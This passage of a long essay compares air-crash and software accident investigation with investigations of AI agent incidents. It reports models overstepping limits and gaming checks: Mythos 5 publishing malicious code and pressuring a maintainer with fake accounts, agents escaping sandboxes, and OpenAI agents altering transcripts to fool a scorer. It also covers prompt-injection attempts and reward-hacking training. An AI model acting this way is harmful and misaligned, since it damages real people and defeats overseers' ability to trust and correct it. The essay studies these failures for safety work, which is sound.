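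When Uber's system finally predicted a collision, it waited one second before acting. Uber had added this delay because false alarms could make the car brake violently. When the delay ended, the car was 0.2 seconds from hitting the pedestrian. Uber had also arranged for Volvo's own emergency braking to be disabled whenever Uber's system was driving.

Uber's engineers had designed the software to discard the history and wait the extra second, so neither was a malfunction. Leveson and Turner had argued 25 years earlier that most computer-related accidents come from errors in the requirements, such as conditions nobody planned for, and that the Therac-25's coding errors were unusual. An investigator who looked only for code that failed to follow the specification would have missed the main software problems in Tempe.

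The NTSB examined the conduct of the operator, Uber and Arizona as well as the software. It named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, since she had been looking at her phone for much of the trip. It also criticised Uber for poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its operators and doing too little to counter people's tendency to stop paying attention when automation usually works. Uber had cut the number of people in each car from two to one. The NTSB attributed Uber's failings to an inadequate safety culture, and also faulted Arizona's oversight of the tests.

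This is a good model for incidents such as Anthropic's, in which a faulty network setting and the model's own behaviour both contributed. The NTSB could describe the software's bad prediction without treating the company's decisions as background. However, its timeline does not explain why the system alternated between "vehicle" and "unknown object", because the logs contained each classification and its time but not the reason for it.

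### Code and weights

Programmers could find, read and change the rule that discarded Herzberg's earlier positions. Recognising objects from sensor data, however, usually depends on a trained model, whose behaviour comes from millions or billions of numerical weights. A programmer can open the file and read these numbers, but won't find a line of code that makes the car confuse a person with a vehicle.

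Suppose, as a simplification, that a model carries on with a forbidden action whenever its score for "continue" is higher than its score for "stop". In one situation the difference is 2, and 10,000 weights each contribute 0.0002 to it:

10,000 × 0.0002 = 2

Removing one weight's contribution reduces the difference to 1.9998, and the model still continues. To change the decision, a developer would have to alter thousands of weights, which also help produce the model's other answers. In a real model the contributions are unequal and interact, so researchers can sometimes find a small group of weights with a large effect, but they still have to test what else that group does.

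| | Fault in code | Disposition in a trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Finding it | Investigators can often trace it to particular lines | It usually depends on many weights, and on the situation |
| Reading it | A programmer can follow what the lines do | The numbers have no direct meaning to a reader |
| Correcting it | A programmer can change the lines | Developers usually retrain the model, which can change other behaviour |
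| Checking the correction | Reading the new code and testing it | Mostly testing |

In the online shop example from earlier sections, if the scaffold dropped the date limit from a deletion request, a programmer could find the faulty line, fix it and read the new code to confirm that it passes the limit on. But if the scaffold is correct and the model itself sometimes chooses the live database in reruns, the developer has no such line to fix. The developer could retrain the model and repeat the test, but even if the mistake did not recur, the model might still make it occasionally, and it might behave differently with another shop's database.

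The contrast is weaker for large programs. Toyota's code was readable in principle, yet two expert teams reached very different conclusions about it. AECL corrected the fault that Hager had found, but another one caused an overdose less than a year later. Code review is still the right method for examining an AI agent's scaffold, tools and sandbox, so investigators should usually start with those parts.

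If the cause does seem to be in the model, Hager's approach is the most useful of the four. He experimented on the machine by changing how the operator typed and watching for the error. Investigators with a saved checkpoint can run similar experiments by changing the model's instructions or surroundings. Hager's result led AECL to code that explained the error, but a trained model usually has no such code. Investigators therefore have to test their explanation by predicting what the model will do in situations they haven't tried.

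## Finding out why the agent did it

Investigators have to decide how much an explanation of an agent's behaviour should cover before they test it. Aviation investigators learned this from verdicts of "pilot error", which were often true but rarely useful, because they identified only the last person who could have prevented the crash and left out whatever had made the mistake likely.

### Beyond pilot error

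US law requires the NTSB to establish the probable cause of the accidents it investigates. Its investigators work backwards from the accident and ask whether it would still have happened without each action or condition. The board then states the probable cause and any contributing factors.

In the Air Canada near miss at San Francisco, the pilots mistook a taxiway for their runway, and the NTSB investigated why. The parallel runway was closed and dark that night, and the pilots had not taken in the notice about it. They expected to see two lit runways, so they mistook their runway for the parallel one and the taxiway for their runway. The board also cited fatigue, poor coordination between the pilots, their failure to set up backup guidance from the instruments, and the way Air Canada had presented the notice.

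The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) makes a checklist of such questions. The psychologists Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann developed it for US military aviation. It has four levels, which also fit the incident in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 uploaded malicious code to PyPI, the public registry of Python software:

| Level | Examples in aviation | Mythos 5 incident |
|---|---|---|
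| Unsafe act | A pilot's error or violation | The model published a malicious package and used stolen credentials |
| Preconditions | Fatigue, bad weather, poor communication | The prompt wrongly stated that there was no internet access and set no limits on where to search |
| Supervision | Inadequate training, known problems left alone | Neither Anthropic nor its partner noticed the open connection or stopped the run |
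| Organisation | Budgets, policies, culture | Anthropic had dropped some training exercises that reward a model for accepting failure |

HFACS divides unsafe acts into errors and violations, depending on whether the pilot knowingly broke a rule. This is close to the distinction between a capability error and misalignment, and applying it requires evidence of what the pilot knew.

Nancy Leveson, who co-wrote the Therac-25 study, prefers to treat an accident as a failure of control by a whole system. Investigators using her method ask what each person or machine that could have kept the system safe was responsible for, what information it had, how it understood the situation, and why its decision made sense at the time. HFACS makes it easier to compare hundreds of accidents. Leveson's method probably suits AI agents better, because the HFACS categories were designed for pilots and may not fit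 agents' failures.

"The model was misaligned" is the AI version of "pilot error". It does not explain why the model behaved that way or why nobody stopped it. "The sandbox was misconfigured" is just as incomplete, because a different model might have found the open connection and not used it.

A second incident occurred in July 2026, when Mythos 5 attacked real people while the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing its hacking ability. AISI had allowed internet access on purpose, so the attack did not depend on a misconfiguration. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs. Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the summer's incidents involved different failures, but that nobody was monitoring the agents in any of them.

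### The July diagnosis

Anthropic concluded in July that the failure was operational, based on what the prompts had told the models. The prompts had ruled out internet access, so the company thought it arguably reasonable for the models to mistake real systems for simulated ones. It saw no sign that any model was pursuing a goal of its own. It was also somewhat reassured that its internal research model, the newest of the three involved, had stopped after recognising that its target was real.

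Mythos 5 had also considered that the internet might be real. It wrote that publishing its package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then decided that the internet was fake because it didn't recognise the authorities that had issued the security certificates and the computers showed the year as 2026. The certificates were genuine and the year was correct.

By September, Anthropic had used four methods to examine whether the models' stated beliefs explained their actions.

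### Reading the chain of thought

Anthropic first read what each model wrote before each action. In about 72% of the reasoning passages in Mythos 5's transcript, the model treated new information as part of the simulation. It did not address whether it was in a simulation in 27% of them, and it clearly recognised a sign of the real internet in only 1%. Researchers then showed the tool results from that transcript, one at a time, to fresh copies of Mythos 5. The copies judged 79% of the results to be evidence of a real system.

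Anthropic concluded that the model could recognise the evidence but that its context had biased it. This is probably right, but the comparison with fresh copies makes the bias look larger than it was. The copies saw each result without the earlier context, which included the prompt's false statement about internet access. That statement gave the original model a legitimate reason to doubt that the system was real. The researchers also asked the copies directly whether the system was real, while the original only had to continue its task.

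The internal model investigated the question much more carefully. It ran tests and reasoned for about 50,000 tokens before wrongly concluding that it was inside a replica of the entire internet. It treated 31% of the evidence as real, while fresh copies of the model judged 66% of it to be real. When Anthropic replayed this deliberation, the model reached the same conclusion 75% of the time, so the original result was not a one-off.

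Besides leaving things out, a biased model may sincerely report its biased conclusion. Reading more of the transcript can't fully solve either problem.

### Asking the model

Anthropic also paused the transcripts at various points, inserted a question from a person and sampled the model's answers. Soon after Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that its actions might affect the real world. By action 250 the figure was about 15%, and it later fell almost to zero.

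It then jumped to about 40% after a compaction, in which the scaffold replaces older text with a summary to save space. A summary contains no new evidence about the internet, so the jump suggests the model's answers depended partly on how its history was presented. Anthropic also told the model that its answer was a private note operators wouldn't read, which raised its rate of admitting possible harm from 13% to 27%.

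When Mythos 5 admitted some chance of harm, researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56% of cases it withdrew the admission and insisted that everything was simulated. It stopped or reduced its attack in only 7%. These contradictions are good evidence that its answers were not all honest reports of a settled belief, though they don't show which answers were false.

Claude Opus 4.7 gave a different explanation. It usually acknowledged that its target was a real company, but in 75% of its answers it also claimed to have permission. When Anthropic asked who had given that permission and whether it covered a real company's systems, the model always admitted that it had no such permission.

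The internal model also admitted at least some bias every time, after a question that described how it had explained away the evidence. Crash investigators avoid such leading questions because witnesses may simply agree, and a language model may do the same. Anthropic found that wording affected the answers. "What's going on?" often got a different reply from a direct question about the internet.

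### Editing the evidence

In its resampling experiments, Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from the point where it was about to commit to the package, adding realistic details such as information from genuine certificates. The share of reruns in which the model mentioned that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the sandbox stayed at about 45%.

A line stating unambiguously that the host was live on the public internet had much more effect. It cut uploads by the original route to zero, although in 22% of the reruns the model looked for a simulated way to upload the package instead. This suggests the model was not completely indifferent to whether its target was real.

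Momentum also affected whether the model stopped. Mythos 5 stopped immediately in 90% of reruns when a reminder of the task's limits was the last thing it read, but it stopped in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. An investigator who found the reminder in the transcript might think the model had simply ignored it, and miss how much the timing mattered.

The same method cast doubt on July's most reassuring observation, that the internal model had backed off after recognising a real company. When Anthropic restarted the model from that point, it backed off again within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns. Inserting a statement into its reasoning that the company was real raised this to 100%, and inserting one that everything was simulated lowered it to zero. The distinction affected what the model did, but it may have stopped in the original run only by chance.

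The internal model may also have carried on because it had no way to quit. Its assigned target had shut down automatically after 24 hours, which made the task impossible. When Anthropic changed the instructions to let the model abandon the task without penalty, it quit in every rerun within four turns of discovering the shutdown. In the January incident, the early Opus 4.6 checkpoint had tried to give up eight times, but a fault in the scaffold prevented it from quitting.

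Resampling has weaknesses. Inserted text may look out of place, a simulated tool may respond unrealistically, and the model may continue an attack partly because its earlier harmful actions are still in the transcript. Anthropic also relied on AI graders to classify most of the results. It has more confidence in differences between two conditions than in any single rate, because a grader that is too strict in one will usually be too strict in the other.

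### Looking inside the model

Finally, Anthropic studied the models' activations, the numbers inside them. One tool, the template lens, measures how strongly activations resemble the pattern that usually precedes a particular word. Another, a natural language autoencoder (NLA), turns activations into a written description.

When Mythos 5 described its environment as simulated, the template lens detected words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions, compared with 8.2% in similar control passages. Of the 234 actions whose reasoning called the environment simulated, 44 had NLA descriptions suggesting it was real. Both results hint that the model had doubts it did not write down.

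The evidence is weak, as Anthropic acknowledges. NLA descriptions can contain made-up details. A description such as "building a justification for continuing" may only summarise an argument the model is openly writing. To interpret the 44 cases, an investigator would also want to know how often the tool's output suggests that simulated surroundings are real.

Anthropic says it trusts chains of thought and follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. That trust seems too high given what went wrong in July. Anthropic's best evidence came from checking those statements against resampled behaviour, a method that didn't depend on the model explaining itself accurately.

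### Three different explanations

| | Mythos 5 | Internal research model | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it described its target | Part of a simulation | Part of a replica of the internet, until it recognised a real company | A real company that was part of the exercise |
| What changed its behaviour | An unambiguous statement that the host was real, or a recent reminder of the task's limits | Certainty that the target was real, or permission to quit | Signs that it lacked permission |
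| Most likely explanation | Biased reasoning and recklessness | Biased reasoning, made worse by an impossible task | A reckless assumption of permission |

Evidence that the company was real made almost no difference to Opus 4.7. The model acted against the target in about 69% of unmodified reruns and 67% of reruns that included a record showing the business had existed for years. A banner forbidding access cut this to 23%, and in nearly all of those reruns the model only read things and changed nothing. A firmer note from the operator cut it to zero, so a prompt with clear limits would probably have prevented the attack. Mythos 5 is more worrying because much stronger evidence about its situation often did not change what it did.

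### How strong is the evidence?

A likelihood ratio measures how much a result favours one explanation over another. It is the probability of the result under the first explanation divided by its probability under the second.

Suppose investigators edit a transcript to tell the model that its target is real, then rerun it ten times. If the model had made a sincere mistake, they expect it to continue the harmful action in 20% of reruns. If it was indifferent to the harm, they expect 80%. It continues in eight of the ten:

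(0.8⁸ × 0.2²) / (0.2⁸ × 0.8²) = 4⁸ / 4² = 4⁶ = 4,096

The result favours indifference by 4,096 to 1, but the model may have read the edit and not believed it. An agent that sincerely thinks it is in a simulation might treat a message about a real target as part of the exercise. Suppose such an agent would continue in 70% of reruns. The table gives the probability of eight harmful reruns and two harmless ones in a particular order.

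| Explanation | Expected rate of harm | Probability of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere mistake, and the model believes the edit | 20% | 0.0000016 |
| Sincere mistake, but the model disbelieves the edit | 70% | 0.0052 |
| Indifference | 80% | 0.0067 |

The ratio in favour of indifference over disbelief is now only 1.3 to 1. If investigators think a sincerely mistaken model is equally likely to believe or disbelieve the edit, the overall ratio in favour of indifference falls from 4,096 to about 2.6. Even if they give disbelief a 1% chance, the ratio falls to about 125.

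More reruns of the same edit would not help much, because nobody knows the expected rates precisely enough to distinguish 70% from 80%. Investigators need an experiment where the explanations predict clearly different results. For example, they could check whether the model accepts the edit and then whether it continues anyway.

### Testing for disbelief

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, did something close to this for the UK AISI incident. Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer to accept the change. It had also tried to trick other AI coding assistants with hidden instructions. In its reasoning, it called the people it targeted "personas".

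The researchers restarted the model from just before it submitted the code, using a compacted summary of its earlier work. They first removed misleading words such as "persona" and "sim" from the summary. These words show how an agent's guess can be recorded in its notes as if it were a fact. The researchers then added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. A simulator supplied the tool results, so nobody was in danger.

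With about four additions, Mythos 5 began to answer more than half the time that an attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. But when the researchers let it continue working, it attacked in every rerun they observed, even with all 16 additions. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 reruns.

This counts against simple disbelief, since the model could draw the right conclusion from the edited summary when asked. A weaker version of that explanation is still possible, because the model might reason differently when working than when questioned, and so might not have drawn the same conclusion before attacking. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model's alignment training may have worked better for answering direct questions than for long, difficult tasks.

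The researchers favour motivated reasoning as the explanation, meaning that the model's drive to finish the task influenced what it concluded about the evidence. For example, Mythos 5 repeatedly argued that the maintainer must be simulated because the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, even though many human programmers keep such files. The researchers identified 15 kinds of invalid argument, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Less capable models used these arguments less than Mythos 5 did, so a lack of ability is an unlikely explanation.

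The model's errors all supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, but this is weaker evidence of motivated reasoning than it seems. The maintainer was real, so a bad argument was always more likely to support that wrong conclusion. A fairer test would include cases where the person is simulated and the model can finish its task only by treating them as real. If the model's errors then favoured "real", motivated reasoning would be a much stronger explanation.

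Together, the two investigations make it hard to believe that Mythos 5 made an honest mistake and would have stopped once corrected. They are also evidence against total indifference, because an unambiguous statement or prohibition usually did stop it. Recklessness with biased reasoning fits best, but there may be no single answer to whether the model really believed what it said, because its statements change so much with context.

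METR has not yet published results from its own investigation of the Anthropic incidents. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written by three METR staff, is based only on Anthropic's report, so it is no substitute for an independent examination of the transcripts. The closest thing so far to an outside check is UK AISI's examination of a different incident, which happened in its own tests.

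### When the replication really is a simulation

Both organisations built new test scenarios to find out how common the behaviour was. The table shows how often three Anthropic models misbehaved in them. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 are newer than Mythos 5.

| Test | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: at least one severely harmful action in a hacking exercise | 82% | 31% | 33% |
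| Anthropic: attempted escape from a sandbox during other technical work | 59% | 15% | 0% |
| UK AISI: attempted delivery of malicious code to an uninvolved party | 60% | 1% | 0.3% |

Mythos 5 did worst of the three each time. The exact rates are less meaningful, because Anthropic's hacking test counted a wider range of harmful actions than UK AISI's and used an AI auditor that tried to elicit them. Järviniemi and colleagues also found the behaviour in a non-Anthropic model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which attempted delivery in 32% of runs.

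All these tests were simulations, so they can't settle whether a model wrongly treats real targets as fake. In every severely harmful run of Anthropic's hacking exercise, the model had written that something about the situation was fake, and it was right. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs, and in the other 24% it called the systems real but the people bots or actors.

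The simulations could also make newer models look safer than they are, because a model may behave better when it suspects someone is testing its alignment. In UK AISI's scenarios, Mythos 5 raised the possibility of such a test in only 2% of runs, while the newer Anthropic models raised it much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not tell how much of the improvement was real. They recommend treating harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model writes that it is in a simulation, because models have written the same thing while attacking real people.

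### How training contributed

An investigator following Leveson would also ask how Mythos 5 came to reason this way. Anthropic found no definitive root cause but found a training decision that probably contributed.

Some of Anthropic's training exercises give the model an impossible task and reward it only for accepting failure without trying to get around the obstacle. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with early forms of these exercises and another without them. The version trained without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, so Anthropic released it. The company now considers removing the exercises a mistake.

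It later tested this by continuing training from the same intermediate checkpoint with a wider set of alignment exercises. On a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, the new model averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. This is stronger evidence than a comparison between two finished products, which would differ in many other ways. But the test used only 12 simulated scenarios, and a better score on them does not prove that the model would have left PyPI alone.

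Anthropic also found training episodes in which the model excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that a website was simulated. These made up about 0.025% of Mythos 5's episodes, and the websites really were simulated. Such training could teach a model to assume that unfamiliar surroundings are fake and that harmful actions there don't matter. Anthropic suspects that training taught the first assumption, but the rate of such excuses fell during training, so Anthropic has not shown that training rewarded them.

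### Which step caused the failure?

Anthropic chose its resampling points by reading the transcripts. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) proposes a more systematic method, in which software restarts the agent from each step, lets it make that decision again, and measures how often the failure still occurs. According to Shah, AI judges that only read transcripts identify the responsible step about 14% of the time on one leading benchmark.

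Suppose the online shop's agent lists the databases, chooses one, sends the deletion command and reports success. The reruns might give these results:

| Restarted from | Live database deleted |
|---|---|
| Listing the databases | 25% of reruns |
| Choosing a database | 25% |
| Sending the command | 100% |
| Reporting success | 100% |

Restarting from the first step makes a large difference, but only because the agent then has to choose the database again. Shah therefore looks for the latest step at which a fresh decision still changes the outcome. Here that step is the choice of database, and the command was just a result of it.

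Two mistakes can also cause a failure together. Suppose the agent chooses the wrong database and then skips a check that would have caught the error, and that each mistake happens 30% of the time when the agent makes the decision again. The original run, with both mistakes, always ends in deletion. Redoing one decision cuts the risk to 30%, and redoing both cuts it to 9%. The contribution of the first mistake depends on whether the second is still there:

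With the second mistake kept: 100 − 30 = 70 percentage points

With the second decision redone: 30 − 9 = 21 percentage points

Average: 45.5 percentage points

By symmetry, the second mistake also contributes 45.5 points, so together they account for the full 91-point reduction. This average, called the Shapley value, lets investigators avoid blaming one mistake for a failure that needed both. In an artificial test where the correct total was known to be 0.91, Shah's program assigned 0.44 to one step and 0.45 to the other.

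Shah validated the method only on such artificial cases, with tools that had no real effects. The Mythos 5 incident had about 1,880 actions, so 30 reruns from each action would require over 56,000 continuations, many of them long. Investigators would probably have to start with a few suspicious points, as Anthropic did. The method also can't find a cause present in every rerun, such as a bad system prompt, unless somebody edits it.

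Researchers also disagree about when a successful rerun identifies a cause. *CausalFlow* (2026) holds a step responsible if at least one of several proposed replacements leads to success. But an unchanged agent that succeeds 7% of the time has about a 52% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts by luck. *ReplayRCA* (2026) accounts for this by comparing the success rate after a repair with the rate without one. Any incident report that claims to have found the responsible step should include that comparison. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) likewise calls for a reporting standard based on actual reruns.

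### Whom were the OpenAI agents trying to fool?

Concealment often looks like the clearest evidence of bad intent. A pilot who pulls the flight recorder's circuit breaker before a crash seems to know he is doing something wrong. Some of OpenAI's agents altered their transcripts, which raises the suspicion that they were hiding the attack from people.

In the reasoning METR saw, however, the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, not people. They had worked out how to generate the secret codes, or flags, that proved they had completed their hacking tasks, but a paper about the evaluation led them to expect that the scorer would reject any flag obtained by cheating. An agent that had already seen its flag called itself "poisoned", because it thought the scorer would find the flag in its transcript and disqualify it unless the transcript was altered.

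This motive is evidence against a plan to hide the attack from OpenAI's staff, and it fits the agents' other efforts to learn how the test worked. It is also consistent with an experiment in which Anthropic recreated a simplified version of the attack. None of Anthropic's production models attacked the simulated Hugging Face, but a version of Opus 4.8 deliberately trained to cheat for rewards did so in 38% of runs.

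Despite this finding, deceiving the scorer was misalignment, because the scorer acted on OpenAI's behalf. An altered transcript could also have misled a person who read it. The finding doesn't show that the agents would have been honest with people. If they expected only a program to read their transcripts, they had no reason to write about deceiving anyone else.

Some agents also risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, which is surprising if each cared only about its own score. But many had impossible tasks or thought they were already disqualified, so they may have had little to lose. To tell these motives apart, investigators could rerun the agents with solvable tasks, tell some that a person would read the transcript and others that only a program would, and compare how often each group altered the transcript.

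## Who investigates, and with what powers

An experiment like that requires using the model, and OpenAI had restricted access to the main one. METR could ask to use it but could not compel OpenAI to agree. After an air accident in the United States, federal law lets the NTSB alone decide what test to run on a broken part, who carries it out and who may watch. The NTSB doesn't need the manufacturer's permission.

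### What makes the NTSB independent

Congress set up the board in 1967 inside the Department of Transportation, which also contains the aviation regulator, the FAA. Investigators could therefore end up criticising their own department, so in 1974 Congress made the board a separate agency. *Fly By*, by Featherston and Sterman, quotes the 1974 act's reasoning that no agency could do this work properly "unless it is totally separate and independent from any other".

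The president nominates the board's five members and the Senate confirms them. They serve five-year terms, and no more than three may belong to the same political party. Congress provides the money, so the board does not depend on fees from the companies it investigates.

The NTSB can't write safety rules or punish an airline for breaking them. It can only recommend changes, which the FAA may reject, as it did with cockpit video. But this also means investigators have no rules of their own to defend when they ask whether bad rules contributed to a crash.

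The board has much more power over evidence. It can take custody of wreckage, inspect and copy records, and subpoena documents and witnesses. If a company ignores a subpoena, the board can ask a federal court to enforce it.

None of this fully protects the board from the White House. In May 2025 President Trump removed its vice-chairman, Alvin Brown, before his term ended.

### How companies take part

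The NTSB's aviation office has about 120 people and investigates more than 1,200 accidents and incidents each year. Outside organisations lend it experts through the party system. By law, the FAA is always a party. The NTSB chooses the others for their knowledge, and they typically include the airline, the manufacturers and the unions.

The parties' engineers join working groups led by NTSB investigators. One group might study the engines and another the maintenance records. Each party signs an agreement to follow the board's rules and must tell the investigators everything it learns. Lawyers and insurers may not take part.

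The parties help establish the facts, but NTSB staff write the analysis and the board members vote on the probable cause. A manufacturer can submit its own account of the accident, which the NTSB publishes with the other evidence, but the manufacturer cannot edit the board's report.

The NTSB can remove a party that breaks its rules from an investigation. In March 2018 a Tesla using the company's Autopilot system hit a highway barrier in Mountain View, California, killing the driver. The NTSB removed Tesla as a party to the investigation for making public statements about the cause, though Tesla said it had already decided to leave. The investigation continued, and in 2020 the board found that Autopilot had steered the car out of its lane and that the driver had probably been distracted by a game on his phone. In a dispute with a company, the NTSB may lose the company's help but keeps its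 right to the evidence, whereas METR would have lost both.

In a 2000 study, the research organisation RAND Corporation found that the party system worked well enough in most cases, but warned that parties facing lawsuits had a conflict of interest that could damage an investigation or public trust in it. The FAA can also have a conflict, because its own oversight may have contributed to an accident.

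Staff shortages make the problem worse. Featherston and Sterman found that between 2015 and 2023 the NTSB sent nobody to the scene of about one in five fatal crashes, leaving the work to the FAA or others. In October 2020 a small plane crashed near Buffalo, New York, killing its pilot, Steve Barnes, and his niece. The NTSB sent nobody to the site, citing the pandemic, and its staff examined the recovered wreckage about six weeks later. The board concluded that Barnes had lost control "for undetermined reasons". A senior NTSB adviser told Featherston and Sterman that the board had lost no information by not going, but nobody can now check what its investigators might have noticed at the site.

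In investigations of large accidents, the parties' competing interests offer some protection against one-sided evidence. An airline would often prefer the cause to be a faulty part, and the part's manufacturer would prefer it to be poor maintenance, so each has a reason to challenge the other's evidence. An inquiry that gets evidence only from the company under investigation lacks this check.

### Six days at OpenAI

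The table compares the NTSB's position with the terms on which METR and Redwood investigated OpenAI's agents.

| | NTSB after an air accident | METR and Redwood at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Why the investigation happens | Federal law requires it | OpenAI agreed to it |
| Questions | Anything that bears on the cause | Seven agreed questions, one of them added by OpenAI |
| Period covered | As far back as the evidence leads | 26 June to 13 July, set by OpenAI |
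| People | Staff of about 430 for all kinds of transport | Three |
| Time | Often more than a year | Six days on site |
| Evidence | Custody of wreckage, access to records, subpoenas | What OpenAI agreed to provide |
| Money | Congress | No fee, but free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000 |
| Final text | The board decides | METR wrote it, and OpenAI could redact non-public information |

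The agreed questions covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they hid their actions or worked together, and whether the test had contributed. METR could not investigate whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI's safeguards, its handling of the incident and the models' training were also out of scope. Of the four HFACS levels, METR could study the unsafe acts and some of their preconditions, but not supervision or the organisation, as if an air accident inquiry could examine the pilots and the weather but not the airline.

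The original plan allowed only two days on site. METR started with about 80 transcripts, and OpenAI then added about 200 more. OpenAI supplied the full contents of the agents' message board late on the last day. METR wrote in its first draft that it could not draw confident conclusions. If the work had ended there, the report would have missed the falsified tool results.

OpenAI deserves credit for inviting the investigators back twice, but the decision was OpenAI's each time. On 3 August METR proposed a much broader set of data, but offered to continue without it if the report described the gaps. OpenAI chose that option because collecting the data would take too long. Nine days later, after its own check showed how much was missing, OpenAI offered a more complete set. An investigator with subpoena power could have required the data without waiting for OpenAI to change its mind.

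METR also had to rely on OpenAI's word for some important facts. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted and that METR was missing no critical steps from the period between 26 June and 6 July. METR saw no signs of redaction, but it could not search OpenAI's systems.

The free credits are a smaller problem than a fee would have been, because METR spent them on the investigation and could not keep them. The analysis cost about $67,000 a day, and few outside groups could have paid for it themselves.

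OpenAI's control over the text affected what METR published. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased others. METR also changed some of the report's structure, emphasis and tone after comments from OpenAI. However, it kept the right to describe the terms of the investigation, and it states on the first page that the report discloses anything else OpenAI removed that was important to METR's conclusions. These terms were better than those for METR's earlier review of OpenAI's safety tests for an open-weight model, when METR had to submit its public post to OpenAI for approval (METR 2025).

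### Why METR accepted

Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, said that people would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer restricted a crash investigation the way OpenAI did, according to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI’s reports on its AI agents’ attack on Hugging Face*. He is right about the restrictions, but an aircraft manufacturer must let investigators in, whereas OpenAI chose to and could have published only its own account.

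METR accepted the terms partly because it depends on good working relationships with AI companies and worried that a difficult investigation would discourage them from inviting outsiders after the next incident. It also thought there was great value in bringing in outside researchers early, while OpenAI was still investigating. METR acknowledges that its concerns about relationships and future invitations affected its judgment calls while drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, but it stands by its substantive conclusions.

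This was probably the right decision, because the public learned far more from METR's report than it would have from OpenAI alone. But readers can't tell which judgment calls METR would have made differently if it had not needed OpenAI's goodwill. METR took no fee and still felt this pressure, so a ban on payments would not be enough to make outside investigators independent.

### Wider access at Anthropic

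METR had described what it wanted in July, before it began work at OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR proposed that companies log incidents systematically and have independent researchers lead, or at least thoroughly review, investigations of the worst ones. The researchers would need to:

- run every model involved and try to reproduce its behaviour
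- read complete transcripts or reconstruct the incident in its original environment
- interview staff
- search the training data for similar behaviour

METR expected a full investigation to take weeks or months, preceded by a narrower one to establish the basic facts. For the deepest investigations, it suggested retraining models without parts of their training data to see whether the behaviour disappeared.

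At OpenAI, METR eventually got nearly complete transcripts and spoke to nine researchers in some depth. It did not get the main model or the training data, so it could describe what the agents did much better than it could explain where the behaviour came from.

The agreement with Anthropic is more generous. It runs for eight weeks and can be extended by mutual agreement, and Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, which should help it determine whether the behaviour was part of a pattern. Anthropic's employees may also share confidential information with the investigators, which matters because engineers often know which logs to ask for.

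Preparing for METR had already led to the discovery of the January incident. The eight-week period announced in September should have ended in early November unless the two sides extended it, and METR has not yet published its findings.

The agreement still depends on Anthropic's consent, and the company could refuse an extension just as a difficult finding emerged. It would then have to explain the refusal in public, which is some protection, but only as long as the company cares about its reputation for openness.

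### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The United States has already tried a board with independent experts but no subpoena power. Cybersecurity specialists had wanted a "cyber NTSB" since at least 1991, according to *Learning from Cyber Incidents* (Knake, Shostack and Wheeler, 2021). The paper, which drew on workshops with more than 70 experts, concluded that companies that volunteer information after an attack control the story and leave out what makes them look bad. It said a board would probably need subpoena power to reconstruct events properly.

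President Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2021, and it began work in February 2022. Its 15 members came from government agencies, including the FBI and the NSA, and from private companies. Robert Silvers, a homeland security official, chaired it, and Heather Adkins of Google was his deputy. Members kept their other jobs. The board could not issue subpoenas, and Congress never acted on a 2023 proposal from the Department of Homeland Security to give it that power.

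Biden ordered the board to start with SolarWinds, a Russian hacking campaign that had reached several federal agencies through a software supplier. Knake and colleagues thought the board might learn something about this incident without subpoenas because it was so prominent. The board never published a review of SolarWinds and began instead with a flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of free software.

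Its best-known report, published in April 2024, examined an intrusion in which hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read the email of senior US officials. The board found that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and that its security culture was inadequate. Adkins, whose employer competes with Microsoft, did not serve as deputy chair for that review.

The board also got Microsoft to correct its public explanation. In September 2023 the company had said the key probably leaked through a crash dump, a copy of a computer's memory saved when a program fails. It had not found a crash dump containing the key, and it admitted this publicly in March 2024, after repeated questions from the board. Anthropic's first explanation of its own incidents also claimed too much, and Anthropic corrected it after investigating further itself. A company less willing to re-examine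 its conclusions may need an outsider to keep questioning them.

So subpoenas aren't always necessary. But Microsoft had unusually strong reasons to cooperate, since the victims included the US government, one of its most important customers. An AI company whose agent attacks a small business would be under much less pressure.

In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed the members of the Department of Homeland Security's advisory committees, including this board. The board was investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against American telephone companies. Because the board existed under an executive order, the administration could halt its work without Congress, whereas abolishing the NTSB would require a new law.

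### Who would appoint, pay and compel

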